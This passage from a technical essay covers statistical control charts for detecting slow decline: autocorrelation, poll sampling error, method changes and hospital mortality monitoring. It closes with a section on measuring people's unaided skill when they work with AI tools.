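Wider limits allow for the extra variance. The variance of an EWMA is (1 + φ(1 − λ))/(1 − φ(1 − λ)) times as large for first-order autoregressive readings as for independent ones. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2 the factor is 2.33, so the EWMA's standard deviation rises from a third of a sigma to about half a sigma, and the limits must widen in proportion. For the CUSUM with k = 0.5, h must rise from 5 to about 13 to restore the interval of 938 readings between false alarms. By the same rough approximation, the mean delay in detecting a one-sigma fall then rises from 10 readings to 25, and the delay for a half-sigma fall rises from 38 to 78.

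The second repair uses the model to forecast each reading from the previous one as μ + φ(Xₜ₋₁ − μ). The difference between the reading and the forecast is the *residual*. If the model is right, the residuals are the shocks εₜ, which are independent, so the standard limits apply to them.

Residuals can understate a lasting change in the mean. Suppose the mean falls by 4 points and φ = 0.5. The first forecast after the fall is based on a reading from before it, so the first residual is 4 points low on average. The next forecast is based on a reading that is already 4 points down on average, and it carries over half of that drop, so this residual and later ones are only 2 points low on average. Statisticians call this *forecast recovery*. After the first reading, the residuals reflect only a share 1 − φ of the shift, which is a tenth when φ = 0.9.

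*Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes* (Tang, 2011) gives a worse case, a model in which the mean itself wanders. With Tang's values, the trace shrinks by a tenth with each reading and has almost disappeared after 50. The model's forecast is an EWMA of past readings with a weight of 0.1, the same moving baseline that hid a steady decline in the previous section. An analyst who lets software choose the best forecasting model can therefore build a moving baseline into a chart by accident.

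*Combined Quality Control Scheme for Monitoring Autocorrelated Process* (Tyagi and Yadav, 2024) reports run lengths that show the effect. It expresses shifts as multiples of the standard deviation of the shock ε, and its residual chart is set to give one false alarm in about 370 readings. A shift of 0.5 took 24 readings to detect when φ was 0, 69 when φ was 0.5, and 295 when φ was 0.9. In the last case, alarms would be only slightly more frequent after the shift than before it. When φ was 0.5, the residuals kept half of the shift, so a shift of 1.0 took 24 readings to detect, the same as a shift of 0.5 in independent data.

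The choice of unit exaggerates these differences somewhat. Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, report that a residual EWMA took 28 readings to detect a shift of half a shock standard deviation in independent data and 354 when φ was 0.9. But at φ = 0.9 the standard deviation of the readings (sigma) is 2.3 times that of the shocks, so the same shift is only 0.22 sigma. Correlation still slows detection a great deal when shifts are measured in sigma. At φ = 0.9, a shift of three shock standard deviations (1.3 sigma) took 50 readings to detect, while a shift of 1.5 sigma in independent data took fewer than six.

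The problem behind forecast recovery also affects charts of the raw readings. Correlation removes information about a shift, and neither charting residuals nor widening the limits on the raw data can restore it. For a lasting shift of δ sigma, the information in each residual after the first is (δ²/2) × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). Wider limits on the raw data slow detection by the same factor.

This helps to explain Lu and Reynolds's (2001) comparison of the two repairs for CUSUM charts. Charts of the raw observations did as well as charts of residuals, except when autocorrelation was high and the shift was large. In that case, the first residual after the shift can be enough to trigger an alarm. With φ = 0.9, a two-sigma fall produces a first residual 4.6 times the standard deviation of the shocks, although the reading is only two sigma below the mean.

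Other comparisons mostly agree. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found that an ordinary EWMA still detected shifts in correlated data quite well, but that charts based on a forecasting model were usually preferable for shifts larger than two standard deviations. For Shewhart charts, Wieringa preferred adjusted limits to the standard residual chart when autocorrelation was positive, and the residual chart when it was negative. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) compared charts that monitor several correlated measurements together. In one case with a small shift, the chart of raw data took 95 readings on average to signal, and the residual chart took 228.

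Chin and Apley disagree, saying that residual charts generally perform better and are more straightforward to design. Some of the charts they study are designed to detect the specific pattern that forecast recovery leaves. With φ = 0.9 and a shift of four shocks, one of these signalled after 8 readings, compared with 29 for a residual EWMA, but for a shift of half a shock it was slightly slower than the EWMA. Larsen and colleagues also built a chart around this pattern. It detected shifts about as fast as a well-tuned CUSUM of residuals and was more likely to identify correctly when the shift began. *Control charts based on residuals for monitoring processes with correlated observations* (1993) concluded that no chart it examined was good in every situation.

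Raw readings with wider limits are the better default for detecting slow decline. The advantage of residuals comes from the large first forecast error after a sudden shift, which a slow drift never produces. The raw chart is also easier to explain because it shows the pass rate itself rather than its distance from a forecast.

Both repairs depend on a good estimate of φ. Chin and Apley's sensitivity formula implies that if the true coefficient is 0.9 and the analyst uses 0.89, the variance of a slow residual EWMA will be about 20% larger than expected. Few organisations could estimate φ that precisely. With a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.09 for 100 readings and about 0.17 for 25 annual readings. If the analyst uses 0.4 when the true value is 0.5, long sums of residuals have 44% more variance than the limits were set for. Setting the limits for a coefficient somewhat above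 the estimate is safer, but it delays detection.

Another option is to average the monthly readings by quarter. With φ = 0.5 from month to month, the correlation between neighbouring quarterly averages is only 0.28, so a simple chart is less misleading. Testing only every third month would reduce the correlation further but leave only a third of the data.

### Sampling error in a poll

Poll results vary because opinion changes and because each poll reaches only some of the population, which adds sampling error. If half of the population trusts an institution, a simple random sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Pollsters weight their respondents to match the population, which usually makes the estimate less precise. The *design effect* is the factor by which weighting and other features of the design increase the variance. A design effect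 of 1.5 raises the standard error to 1.9 points.

If opinion is otherwise steady, a lasting one-point fall in trust is therefore about half a sigma. A sample of 4,000 halves the standard error, so the same fall becomes about one sigma. For a CUSUM of monthly polls set to give one false alarm in 20 years, this shortens the mean detection delay from 20 months to 7.

The larger sample helps much less when true opinion also fluctuates. Suppose opinion varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 2 points. Interviewing more people reduces the sampling error but not this fluctuation. The table shows the mean delay in detecting a one-point fall, calculated with Siegmund's approximation and assuming that the analyst knows how opinion fluctuates. Each chart gives one false alarm in 240 months.

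| Fluctuation in true opinion | Delay with 1,000 people (months) | Delay with 4,000 people (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7 |
| 2 points, independent each month | 31 | 24 |
| 2 points, with φ = 0.5 | 47 | 42 |

In the last row, 3,000 extra interviews a month save five months out of almost four years. Before paying for a larger sample, an organisation should find out how much of the variation between its polls is sampling error, by comparing the variance of past results with the variance expected from its sample size and design effect. If the two are about equal, more interviews will help. If the past variance is twice the expected variance, the money may be better spent on a second question or a second institution that could show whether a fall is widespread.

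Sampling error also makes opinion look less persistent than it is. Suppose opinion has a standard deviation of 2 points and φ = 0.9. In polls of 1,000 people, the correlation between successive results is only 0.46, because nearly half of the variance is independent sampling error. An analyst who fits the simple autoregressive model with φ = 0.46 would conclude that long sums have 2.7 times the variance of independent readings, when the true factor is 10. The analyst can detect the error by checking correlations at longer gaps. Results two months apart have a correlation of 0.42, whereas the simple model predicts 0.22. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) covers persistent series with added random error and provides tables for choosing the limits.

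Rolling averages and repeated interviews with the same panel, both common in polling, add further correlation. Wieringa points out that an EWMA turns independent readings into an autoregressive series with coefficient 1 − λ, and other moving averages have a similar effect. A three-poll average shares two of its three polls with the next one, so successive values have a correlation of two-thirds even if opinion never moves. Charts should therefore use the individual polls. In a panel, an error such as having too many trusting people persists from wave to wave. Much of it cancels when the analyst compares waves, so panels are good at measuring change, but the error shifts as members drop out and new ones join.

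### Does trust have a normal level?

Wider limits help only if the indicator varies around a stable mean. The longest American series on trust gives reason to doubt that measured trust does. It records the share of people who say they trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". The Pew Research Center has compiled results going back to 1958, when the American National Election Study first asked the question.

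The share was 73% in 1958 and 77% in 1964. It fell to about 60% by 1968 and to about 25% by 1980, after the Vietnam War and Watergate. It recovered to above 40% in the mid-1980s, fell to about 20% in 1994, and briefly rose above 50% after the September 2001 attacks. Since 2007 it has stayed at or below about 30%.

The high starting level, which people often treat as normal, rests on two surveys six years apart. A chart with a baseline of 75% and a sigma of 1.9 points would have correctly signalled in the 1960s, then stayed beyond its limit for half a century, including the years when trust was rising. With a baseline from the late 1970s, the 1980s would have looked like a remarkable improvement. The low level since 2007 is the closest thing to a stable mean. A chart based on those years could detect a further fall, but its baseline would already include the earlier loss. Changes this large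 are visible without a CUSUM, but it is difficult to decide which level to compare them with.

Series like this resemble a *random walk*, the autoregressive model with φ = 1, in which each value is the previous value plus a new shock. The variance factor (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) grows without limit as φ approaches 1, and a random walk has no mean to return to. If trust follows a random walk with monthly shocks of 1 point, its standard deviation from the starting point is 11 points after ten years. A chart with limits 6 points on either side of the start would signal after three or four years on average.

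It is hard to say whether that signal is false. Trust really has moved by 6 points, and it has no tendency to return. But the process generating the readings has not changed, and the readings would eventually have crossed some limit anyway. A false-alarm rate is the frequency of signals while the indicator remains at its baseline, and a random walk has no baseline to remain at. An organisation can still calculate how often a chart would signal on a random walk, but that number measures ordinary wandering rather than errors.

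The Dickey–Fuller test is the best-known way to tell a random walk from a series with a stable mean. It checks whether values far from the average tend to be followed by movement back towards it. The test has little power on short series. If φ is really 0.9, it needs well over a hundred readings for an even chance of ruling out a random walk. That is a decade of monthly polls or more than a century of annual ones, so most trust series will be too short to settle the question.

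Charting the monthly changes instead of the levels restores a valid baseline, since the changes in a random walk are independent and average zero. The chart can then detect a lasting downward tendency, but only slowly. If shocks have a standard deviation of 1 point and trust begins to lose 0.2 points a month, a CUSUM with one false alarm in 20 years takes about five years to signal, and trust falls about 12 points in that time. That calculation ignores sampling error, which would make the chart slower still.

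Structural-break tests analyze a whole series retrospectively. The Chow test compares the periods before and after a date that the analyst chooses in advance. The Quandt–Andrews test checks every possible date and uses a stricter threshold to account for testing so many, and the Bai–Perron method can detect several breaks. The latter two can estimate when a change happened, how large it was and how uncertain both estimates are. Unlike a CUSUM, none of these tests needs a baseline period designated as normal.

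Break tests are poor alarms, however. Each test controls the risk of error for a single look at the data, so an analyst who repeats it every month will eventually find a break in a stable series. The tests also need data on both sides of a break, and a common rule excludes the first and last 15% of the series. With 20 years of monthly data, a test that follows this rule cannot detect a break in the latest three years. Random walks are a problem here too. The ordinary test for a linear trend will usually find a significant trend in a long random walk, and standard break tests will often find breaks in one. An organisation with a wandering series can use break tests for a yearly review, but it should present the results as a description of the past.

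### When the method changes

Long series rarely keep the same method throughout, and a new method can shift an indicator even when what it is meant to measure has not changed. In 2014 the Pew Research Center measured one such effect by randomly assigning about 3,000 members of its survey panel to answer the same 60 questions by telephone or on the web. The results differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and by as much as 18. On the telephone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% on the web. People tend to describe themselves more favourably to an interviewer than in a web survey.

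A difference of 5.5 points is almost three sigma for a poll with a standard error of 1.9 points. If an organisation moved a monthly poll from telephone to web and the answers fell by that amount, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would signal at about the third web poll. The signal would correctly show that the readings had changed, but the cause would be the switch to web. A shift in the other direction would be worse, because it could hide a real fall for years.

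Sometimes an organisation has to change its survey method. The General Social Survey had interviewed Americans mainly in person since 1972, but in 2021 the pandemic forced it to collect most answers on the web. Any difference between its 2018 and 2021 results therefore combines changes in society with the effect of the new method.

Falling response rates act more slowly. The response rate for Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. The resulting bias is the share of people who don't respond multiplied by the difference between respondents and non-respondents. If respondents are 5 points more trusting, the poll overstates trust by 3.2 points at a 36% response rate and by 4.7 points at 6%. The fall in response alone would therefore hide a real decline of 1.5 points over two decades. The drift would be larger if the difference between the two groups also grew, for example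 because distrustful people became less willing to talk to pollsters. The chart can't reveal this drift because non-respondents are missing from the data. The best check is a comparison with a separate survey that has a high response rate.

Rewording a survey question, adding a "don't know" option or placing it after a question about a scandal can produce a sudden shift of any size in the results. The simplest protection is to give random halves of the sample the old and new versions at least once before dropping the old one.

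Seasons cause a shift that reverses itself. Suppose stronger candidates take a test in summer and weaker ones in winter, so that the pass rate swings two sigma either side of its mean each year. Even without noise, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 would climb to almost 5 every winter. The usual fix is to use a separate baseline mean for each calendar month. With three years of baseline data, each monthly mean uses only three readings, so a smooth seasonal curve fitted to all 36 readings is more reliable. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier also removes the seasons, but it brings back the moving baseline and hides slow decline.

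When a change of method is unavoidable, the best safeguard is an *overlap period*, in which the organisation runs the old and new methods side by side. Real changes in opinion affect both results, so they cancel when the analyst subtracts the old result from the new one. The average difference estimates the effect of the change in method. The analyst can then *splice* the series by subtracting that difference from later readings and keeping the old baseline.

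Splicing accurately enough for a CUSUM takes many interviews. With 1,000 people in each arm and a design effect of 1.5, the difference between two polls has a standard error of 2.7 points. After twelve monthly rounds, the average difference has a standard error of 0.8 points, or 0.4 sigma. Any error in the splice becomes a permanent error in the baseline. By Siegmund's approximation, if the adjustment makes every later reading 0.4 sigma too low, a chart that should give one false alarm in 938 readings will give one in about 58. An equal error in the other direction would hide most of a half-sigma fall. Cutting the standard error to 0.2 sigma would take a total of about 50,000 interviews in each arm.

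Few organisations have the resources for that, so they should use a year of overlap to check for large breaks. It would easily reveal a difference of 5.5 points. To detect small declines after the switch, the organisation needs a new baseline for the new method, and it should publish the old series and the estimated difference beside it. Continuing the old method in a small yearly sample would also help, because the effect of a method can change. An adjustment that was right in the first year may be wrong ten years later, when people are used to answering on a screen.

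## Results from monitoring surgeons, doctors and hospitals

Medicine has the best-documented record of using these charts on human performance. Hospitals routinely collect data on deaths and complications, and a decline in a surgeon's skill can kill patients. Statisticians and public inquiries have also studied several cases in which doctors or hospitals harmed patients for years before anyone intervened, so the evidence covers both when the charts gave alarms and how people responded.

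### Adjusting for each patient's risk

The death rate among a surgeon's patients depends on their risk before surgery as well as on the surgeon's skill. A *risk-adjusted CUSUM* therefore compares each outcome with the risk a statistical model predicted for that patient, using the weights given earlier for a doubling of the odds of death.

Suppose a surgeon starts taking harder cases, so that patients' risk of death rises from 5% to 15%, but operates as well as before. On an unadjusted chart with a 5% baseline, each death adds 0.64 and each survival subtracts 0.05. If 15% of patients die, the total rises by 0.055 per patient on average and passes a limit of 4.5 after about 80 patients. On the risk-adjusted chart, a death adds 0.55 and a survival subtracts 0.14. The total tends to fall, so any alarm would be due to chance.

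Risk adjustment also stops an easier caseload from hiding a decline. If the predicted risk falls from 15% to 5% but the surgeon's odds of losing a patient become double those predicted, the death rate drops from 15% to 9.5%. An unadjusted chart would show an improvement, but the total on a risk-adjusted chart would tend to rise.

The original paper, *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000), illustrated the method with heart operations, after which 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. Cordier and colleagues charted the results of 45 surgeons in Lyon. They built a separate risk model for each of seven specialties, using factors such as the patient's age, other illnesses and the urgency of the operation. They fitted the models to other operations by the same surgeons, so a surgeon's results in the monitored period could not influence the predictions.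 But the predictions still reflected the group's usual performance, so any loss of skill that all 45 had already suffered would have looked normal.

A model can adjust only for patient characteristics that are recorded. Cordier, Le Thien and colleagues (2024) note in *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* that routine hospital data do not fully capture differences between patients. If a surgeon's patients become frailer in ways the records omit, the chart will show a decline in performance even if the surgeon is operating as well as before.

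### Bristol and Shipman in hindsight

Two British scandals drew statisticians into this work. One was over deaths after children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where a public inquiry examined the years 1984 to 1995. The other was over Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) who murdered more than 200 of his patients, most of them elderly, before his arrest in 1998.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, worked out when a formal test could have raised the alarm over death rates among Bristol's heart patients under one year old and Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. Their test adds up log-likelihood weights as a CUSUM does, but it has a lower boundary, at which the analyst concludes that performance is normal, instead of a reset at zero. With reasonable boundaries, the test could have signalled in Bristol after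 publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register. It raised no alarm for a team of heart surgeons in London.

Monitoring could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison chosen. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a patient he killed in January 1986 was the 65th of 260 confirmed or probable victims, so an alarm at the end of 1985 would have preceded about three-quarters of the killings. An alarm in 1997 would have come only about a year before his arrest.

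Spiegelhalter and Best call the earlier date theoretical because nobody had mortality data for individual GPs. The analysts also knew that Shipman was a murderer when they chose the comparison. An official in 1985 would have had to choose one without knowing that, and then decide whether an alarm justified investigating a doctor for murder.

Testing a chart only on a known killer also leaves its false alarm rate unknown. For the public inquiry into Shipman, a team at Imperial College London ran CUSUMs on data for 1,009 GPs from 1993 to 1999. Spiegelhalter and Best report that Shipman and 11 others crossed the limit, and that deaths in care homes probably explained the other 11 alarms. *Routine mortality monitoring for detecting mass murder in UK general practice* (Guthrie, Love and colleagues, 2008) puts the share of GPs who crossed the limit at 3.3%, or about 33, perhaps because it describes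 a different alarm limit. England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs, so these rates imply alarms for roughly 300 to 850 innocent doctors.

Guthrie and colleagues also simulated monitoring over three years, because general practices changed too often to follow for longer. The CUSUM was the most sensitive chart they tried, but it reliably detected more than half of the simulated killers only when each caused ten extra deaths a year, and it gave many false alarms. Shipman averaged about eleven a year. A GP whose skill was slowly fading would probably cause far fewer extra deaths, so death rates are a poor indicator of an individual GP's skill.

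### Low Apgar scores in birth records

The Apgar score rates a newborn baby's condition from 0 to 10, and doctors regard a score below 7 five minutes after birth as low. Southmead Hospital in Bristol reduced its rate of low scores from 0.86% to 0.44% after it introduced regular emergency training for labour ward staff in 2000. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tested whether CUSUMs could have warned the hospital of a relapse. They estimated the baseline from 15,055 births between 2001 and 2004, then applied the charts to 4,028 births from 2005 in the order they happened.

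Their risk model predicted low scores too poorly to use, so they charted first-time mothers and other mothers separately, with baseline rates of 0.60% and 0.29%. Each chart used one running total to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score and a second to detect a halving.

The chart for first-time mothers signalled a rise after 755 and 1,387 births, and the chart for other mothers did so after 393 and 811. The year ended with 27 low scores, compared with about 18 expected from the baseline. If the rate had not changed, a count that high would occur in about one year in forty, so the rate had probably risen.

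The alarms were weaker evidence, because Sibanda and Sibanda had set a low limit to make the charts sensitive. Their simulated run lengths imply about 1.7 false alarms of a rise each year at this number of births. A limit of 1.5 instead of 1 would have reduced that to about 0.7 a year. But for first-time mothers, the average delay in detecting a 50% rise would have grown from 710 births (about four months) to 1,300 (about eight months).

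After the second alarm on each chart, the rate fell below its baseline, to 0.52% for first-time mothers and 0.24% for others. The alarms did not cause this fall, because the analysis was retrospective and the hospital received no alarms in 2005. Alarms tend to come at the end of an unlucky run, so the results that follow are usually better even if nobody does anything. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, makes the benefits of monitoring hard to measure. If staff had responded to the alarms, the fall would have looked like proof that their response worked.

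### Surgeons early in their careers

Risk adjustment becomes more contentious when it includes the surgeon's own characteristics. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* (Duclos, Carty and colleagues, 2012) covers 2,006 thyroid operations by 19 surgeons in their first eight years of practice at five French hospitals. Over those eight years, the expected rate of palsy of the nerve that controls the vocal cords fell from 15.7% to 3.3%, and the expected length of an operation fell from 139 minutes to 75.

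Duclos and colleagues estimated these curves from 14 of the surgeons and tested the charts on two others. Surgeon A was in the second year of practice and surgeon B in the eighth. The table shows the nerve-palsy signals with and without adjustment for experience. Both versions adjust for differences between patients.

| Surgeon | Adjusted for patients only | Adjusted for patients and experience |
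|---|---|---|
| A (2nd year) | Worse than expected, after 11 operations | Better than expected, after 89 |
| B (8th year) | Better than expected, after 121 and 186 | Worse than expected, after 61 |

The paper treats the charts that adjust for experience as correct and the results of the others as wrong. That is reasonable if a hospital wants to know whether a trainee is learning at a normal pace. But a patient choosing a surgeon cares about the actual risk of nerve damage, which experience affects. Adjusting for a factor removes its effect from the chart, so an analyst should not adjust for anything whose effect the chart is meant to detect.

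The study shows how much the choice matters, but it charted only two surgeons, too few to estimate how often verdicts would reverse. It also simulated the monitoring from previously collected data, so neither surgeon received the signals in time to respond.

### Mortality alerts to English hospitals

Since 2007, Imperial College London has used risk-adjusted CUSUMs to monitor deaths in 122 diagnosis and procedure groups at every general acute hospital organisation in England's National Health Service. When a chart crosses its limit, the team reviews the alert and usually writes to the hospital's chief executive. It also informs the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, which may ask for an investigation.

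Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, of which 654 went to hospitals. They then examined the regulator's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator pursued 154 of these, and the hospitals' own investigations gave the following explanations.

| Finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
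| Problems in care | 51 | 33% |
| Problems in both care and coding | 55 | 36% |
| Errors in coding only | 22 | 14% |
| An unusual mix of patients | 3 | 2% |
| No improvement needed | 17 | 11% |
| No review, or no cause stated | 6 | 4% |

Hospitals found care that could be improved in 69% of the alerts the regulator pursued, but in only 25% did they think that failings might have affected what happened to patients. As a share of all 204 alerts, the figures are 52% and 19%.

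Even these figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Reviewers who know that a hospital has had an alert will look for problems, and a typical review covered 24 patients, so they had many chances to find one. Cecil and colleagues mention another study that found avoidable deaths at every hospital it sampled. They recommend comparing case notes from hospitals with and without alerts, which would show whether poor care is more common at hospitals with alerts.

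Under a different system, run by the regulator's predecessor, hospitals and other health organisations declared each year whether they met a set of standards, and the predecessor compared these declarations with other data. According to Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, it inspected the 10% that looked most suspicious, plus a random sample of the rest. In 2006, inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations they checked in the suspicious group and 13% in the random group. The data therefore helped to direct inspections, but problems were also common among organisations that the data had not flagged. An organisation that monitors skill could also investigate a few randomly chosen groups whose charts have not signalled.

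The alerts were also slow. The median time from a chart crossing its limit to the letter was 15 weeks, and the regulator took a median of another 23 weeks to close the case. Together these add about nine months to the time the CUSUM needs to cross its limit. Outcomes that take years to appear add a further delay. In *CGR-CUSUM*, Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) developed a chart for a Dutch register of joint replacements that uses each implant failure as soon as it happens and counts the time other implants have lasted as evidence of good care.

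The English system's moving baseline is a limitation that matters more for detecting slow decline. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, explain that analysts re-estimate the risk model every year from the latest ten years of national data. They need to do this because hospital mortality has been falling for a long time, and an old model would predict too many deaths. But these updates would also hide part of any gradual decline in care across the country. The system is good for finding hospitals that fall behind the others, but detecting a loss of skill across a whole profession also requires a fixed baseline.

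### The cost of running many charts

A national system runs many charts, so it produces more false alarms than a single chart. The simplest remedy is to raise every chart's limit, but this also delays detection. The next table shows both effects for 100 independent charts, using Siegmund's approximation for monthly data with k = 0.25 and a lasting fall of half a sigma in one indicator.

| False alarms on each chart | False alarms on 100 charts | Mean delay (years) |
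|---|---|---|
| One in 20 years | 5 a year | 1.7 |
| One in 100 years | 1 a year | 2.7 |
| One in 2,000 years | 1 in 20 years | 4.7 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the detection delay less than threefold, but an extra three years could still be unacceptable if patients are being harmed.

The Imperial system's limits give each chart a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. With a chart for each of 122 groups at each of 135 hospital organisations, that amounts to about 16 false alarms a year. Cecil and colleagues calculate that chance could account for 49 of the 255 alerts (19%) between January 2011 and November 2013. They add that the true share may be higher, because some hospitals have a somewhat higher underlying death rate and so need less bad luck to cross the limit.

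Another approach is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. A regulator may accept three false alarms out of 30, but three out of four would discredit the system. The usual method gives each chart a p-value, the probability that an unchanged process would produce a result at least as extreme, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 charts and a target of 10%, it finds the last p-value in the ranking that is no larger than 0.001 times its rank, then signals for that chart and all those ranked before it. A lone signal needs a p-value of 0.001 or less, but if ten charts look bad together, 0.01 is enough for the tenth.

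Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied this idea at the English healthcare regulator, which ran its own mortality charts alongside Imperial's. About 1,200 patient groups, divided between planned and emergency care, at 160 hospital organisations gave almost 200,000 possible CUSUMs. The regulator merged many of the smallest groups. Keeping the false discovery rate below 10% usually required a p-value limit near 0.001. The regulator fixed the limit at 0.001 because one that moved with the data would have been hard to justify to the public. The charts produced about 30 alerts a quarter, few enough for staff to examine individually.

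In the published discussion of the paper, Ian Hunt objected that it left out the main drawback of running so many tests, which is that the chance of detecting a real problem usually falls sharply as the number of tests grows. Controlling the false discovery rate only partly offsets this loss. An organisation should therefore not run any chart it would not act on.

Hospitals also differ by more than sampling error, and ignoring this would make many of their charts signal permanently. The extra variation may come partly from poor risk adjustment and partly from poor care, so allowing for it can hide what the regulator is looking for. Spiegelhalter and colleagues compare two ways to allow for it. The first adds the same between-hospital variance for every hospital, and the second multiplies each hospital's sampling variance by the same factor. In the third quarter of 2006, deaths after emergency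 admission at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital organisation that later became notorious, were beyond the 99.8% limit with the first method but not with the second.

They also chart each hospital against its own past, which can reveal a decline even if its results are still average, and against other hospitals, which can reveal that its results have always been poor.

Combining indicators also reduces the number of charts. If n independent indicators all fall by the same number of sigmas, their standardised average falls by √n times as many. When ten indicators each fall by half a sigma, this average falls by 1.6 sigma if they are independent, but by only 0.67 sigma if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If just one of ten independent indicators falls by a full sigma, the average falls by 0.32 sigma, so the decline is hard to see in the average.

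Multivariate charts avoid this last problem by measuring how far the whole set of indicators has moved from its baseline, allowing for correlations between them. But they usually react to improvements as well as declines, and someone still has to find out which indicator changed. Broad composites have performed poorly in practice. Cecil and colleagues describe an evaluation of a later Care Quality Commission tool that combined 150 indicators into one score per hospital organisation. The score did not predict inspection results, possibly because it hid poor care in individual departments. It is better to start with a few separate charts, each for an indicator that somebody is responsible for, than with one large index.

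### What to do after a signal

An investigation should check the data first, then the mix of cases, then the process of care, and finally the people. Errors in data are common and easy to check for. Half of the hospital investigations that Cecil and colleagues studied found coding problems, often together with problems in care. A change in the mix of cases could explain the signal without any change in care. If neither explains it, the cause may be in the process, such as late test results or too few doctors at weekends. Starting with individuals would put innocent people under suspicion, like the GPs whose patients lived in care homes, and would give staff a reason to hide bad outcomes.

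The English regulator followed a similar order. Its analysts first checked whether an alert came from the way a hospital recorded its data or from inadequate risk adjustment. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, they took up 42 with the hospital. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that many hospitals could explain the alert adequately, and that about 30% of the alerts handled in 2009–10 led to an improvement plan.

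But a hospital can also use each early step as an excuse to go no further. Both the regulator's charts and Imperial's had been signalling for several kinds of patient at Mid Staffordshire since mid-2007. The hospital's managers repeatedly blamed coding problems, and this explanation delayed a full inquiry for months. The regulator began a formal investigation in March 2008 and confirmed the signals, finding sustained excess mortality, particularly among emergency patients, and many organisational failures.

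Hospitals should therefore have to prove any such explanation for an alarm. If a hospital blames coding, independent coders can recode a sample of records without knowing which patients died, and the analyst can recalculate the chart. If the alarm remains, coding doesn't fully explain it. A deadline for each step would keep a series of plausible explanations from delaying the next step.

The English system tended to discount repeated alarms, although they deserve particular attention. The Imperial team did not write to a hospital about an alarm that recurred within nine months, and it withheld alerts for some procedures after hospitals questioned the coding. Of the alerts sent, the regulator pursued 44% of those for hospitals that had had an alert for the same condition in the previous 12 months, compared with 79% of the others.

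Hospitals with repeated alerts also reported problems in care less often, in 52% of cases compared with 75%. An unrecorded feature of their patients may have kept triggering the chart, or the hospitals may have investigated less thoroughly the second time. Cecil and colleagues could not tell which, and the numbers were small.

### Whether monitoring improved outcomes

Deaths fell after the English alerts, but the alerts were probably not the main cause. Cecil and colleagues followed 172 alerts at 93 hospital organisations. The risk of death relative to the predicted risk rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert. Using a model, they estimated that it then fell by 61% over the following nine months. Their published monthly averages show a fall of about 40%, from 1.89 times the expected number of deaths just before the alert to 1.14 times. The 61% figure is consistent with these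 averages only if it compares the risk with the level it would have reached had it kept rising.

The timing is the main reason to doubt that the letters caused the fall in deaths. Deaths had already fallen to 1.29 times the expected number in the first three months after the charts crossed their limits, removing about two-thirds of the excess, and the letters typically arrived after that. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves and acted before the letters came. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, as it may have in the Southmead birth records. Cecil and colleagues conclude that they cannot infer a causal effect.

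A randomised trial avoids this problem, because regression to the mean affects both groups equally. In 2020 Antoine Duclos and colleagues published one in the *BMJ*, covering about 155,000 patients who had digestive surgery at 40 French hospitals. Surgical teams at half of the hospitals received Shewhart control charts of their results every quarter and discussed them in meetings. The rate of major complications and deaths fell by 0.9 percentage points more at these hospitals than at the others, or one fewer such event for every 114 patients. The trial does not show whether a CUSUM would have done better, or whether the charts would have helped without the meetings.

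## Detecting loss of skill among people who work with AI

A hospital that adopts an AI tool can get better results while its doctors become worse at working without it. Its routine figures measure the doctors and the tool together, so the tool's benefit can hide the doctors' loss of skill. That loss matters when the tool is unavailable or makes a mistake somebody needs to notice. To detect the loss, the hospital has to measure *unaided performance*, the results doctors get with the tool switched off.

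Older automation has hidden losses of skill for years. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Assisted results can point the wrong way

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared assisted and unaided performance in a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. It took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, in about fifty mathematics classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an unrestricted chatbot that could supply answers, some with an AI tutor that encouraged them to work through the problem, and a control group practised without AI. All of them then took an exam without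 AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, gives the results relative to the control group:

| Practice tool | Practice scores | Unaided exam scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| AI tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A control chart of practice scores would have signalled an improvement in both AI groups. Asking the students would not have corrected this misleading signal, because Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. A large gain with AI also does not imply a large loss without it, since the tutor raised practice scores most and did no measurable harm to unaided performance.

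The experiment tested how well students learned new material, not whether experts lose skills they already have. A trial with 52 software engineers that Lenharo describes also tested learning. Engineers who had used an AI assistant for a coding task averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, compared with 67% for those who had not.

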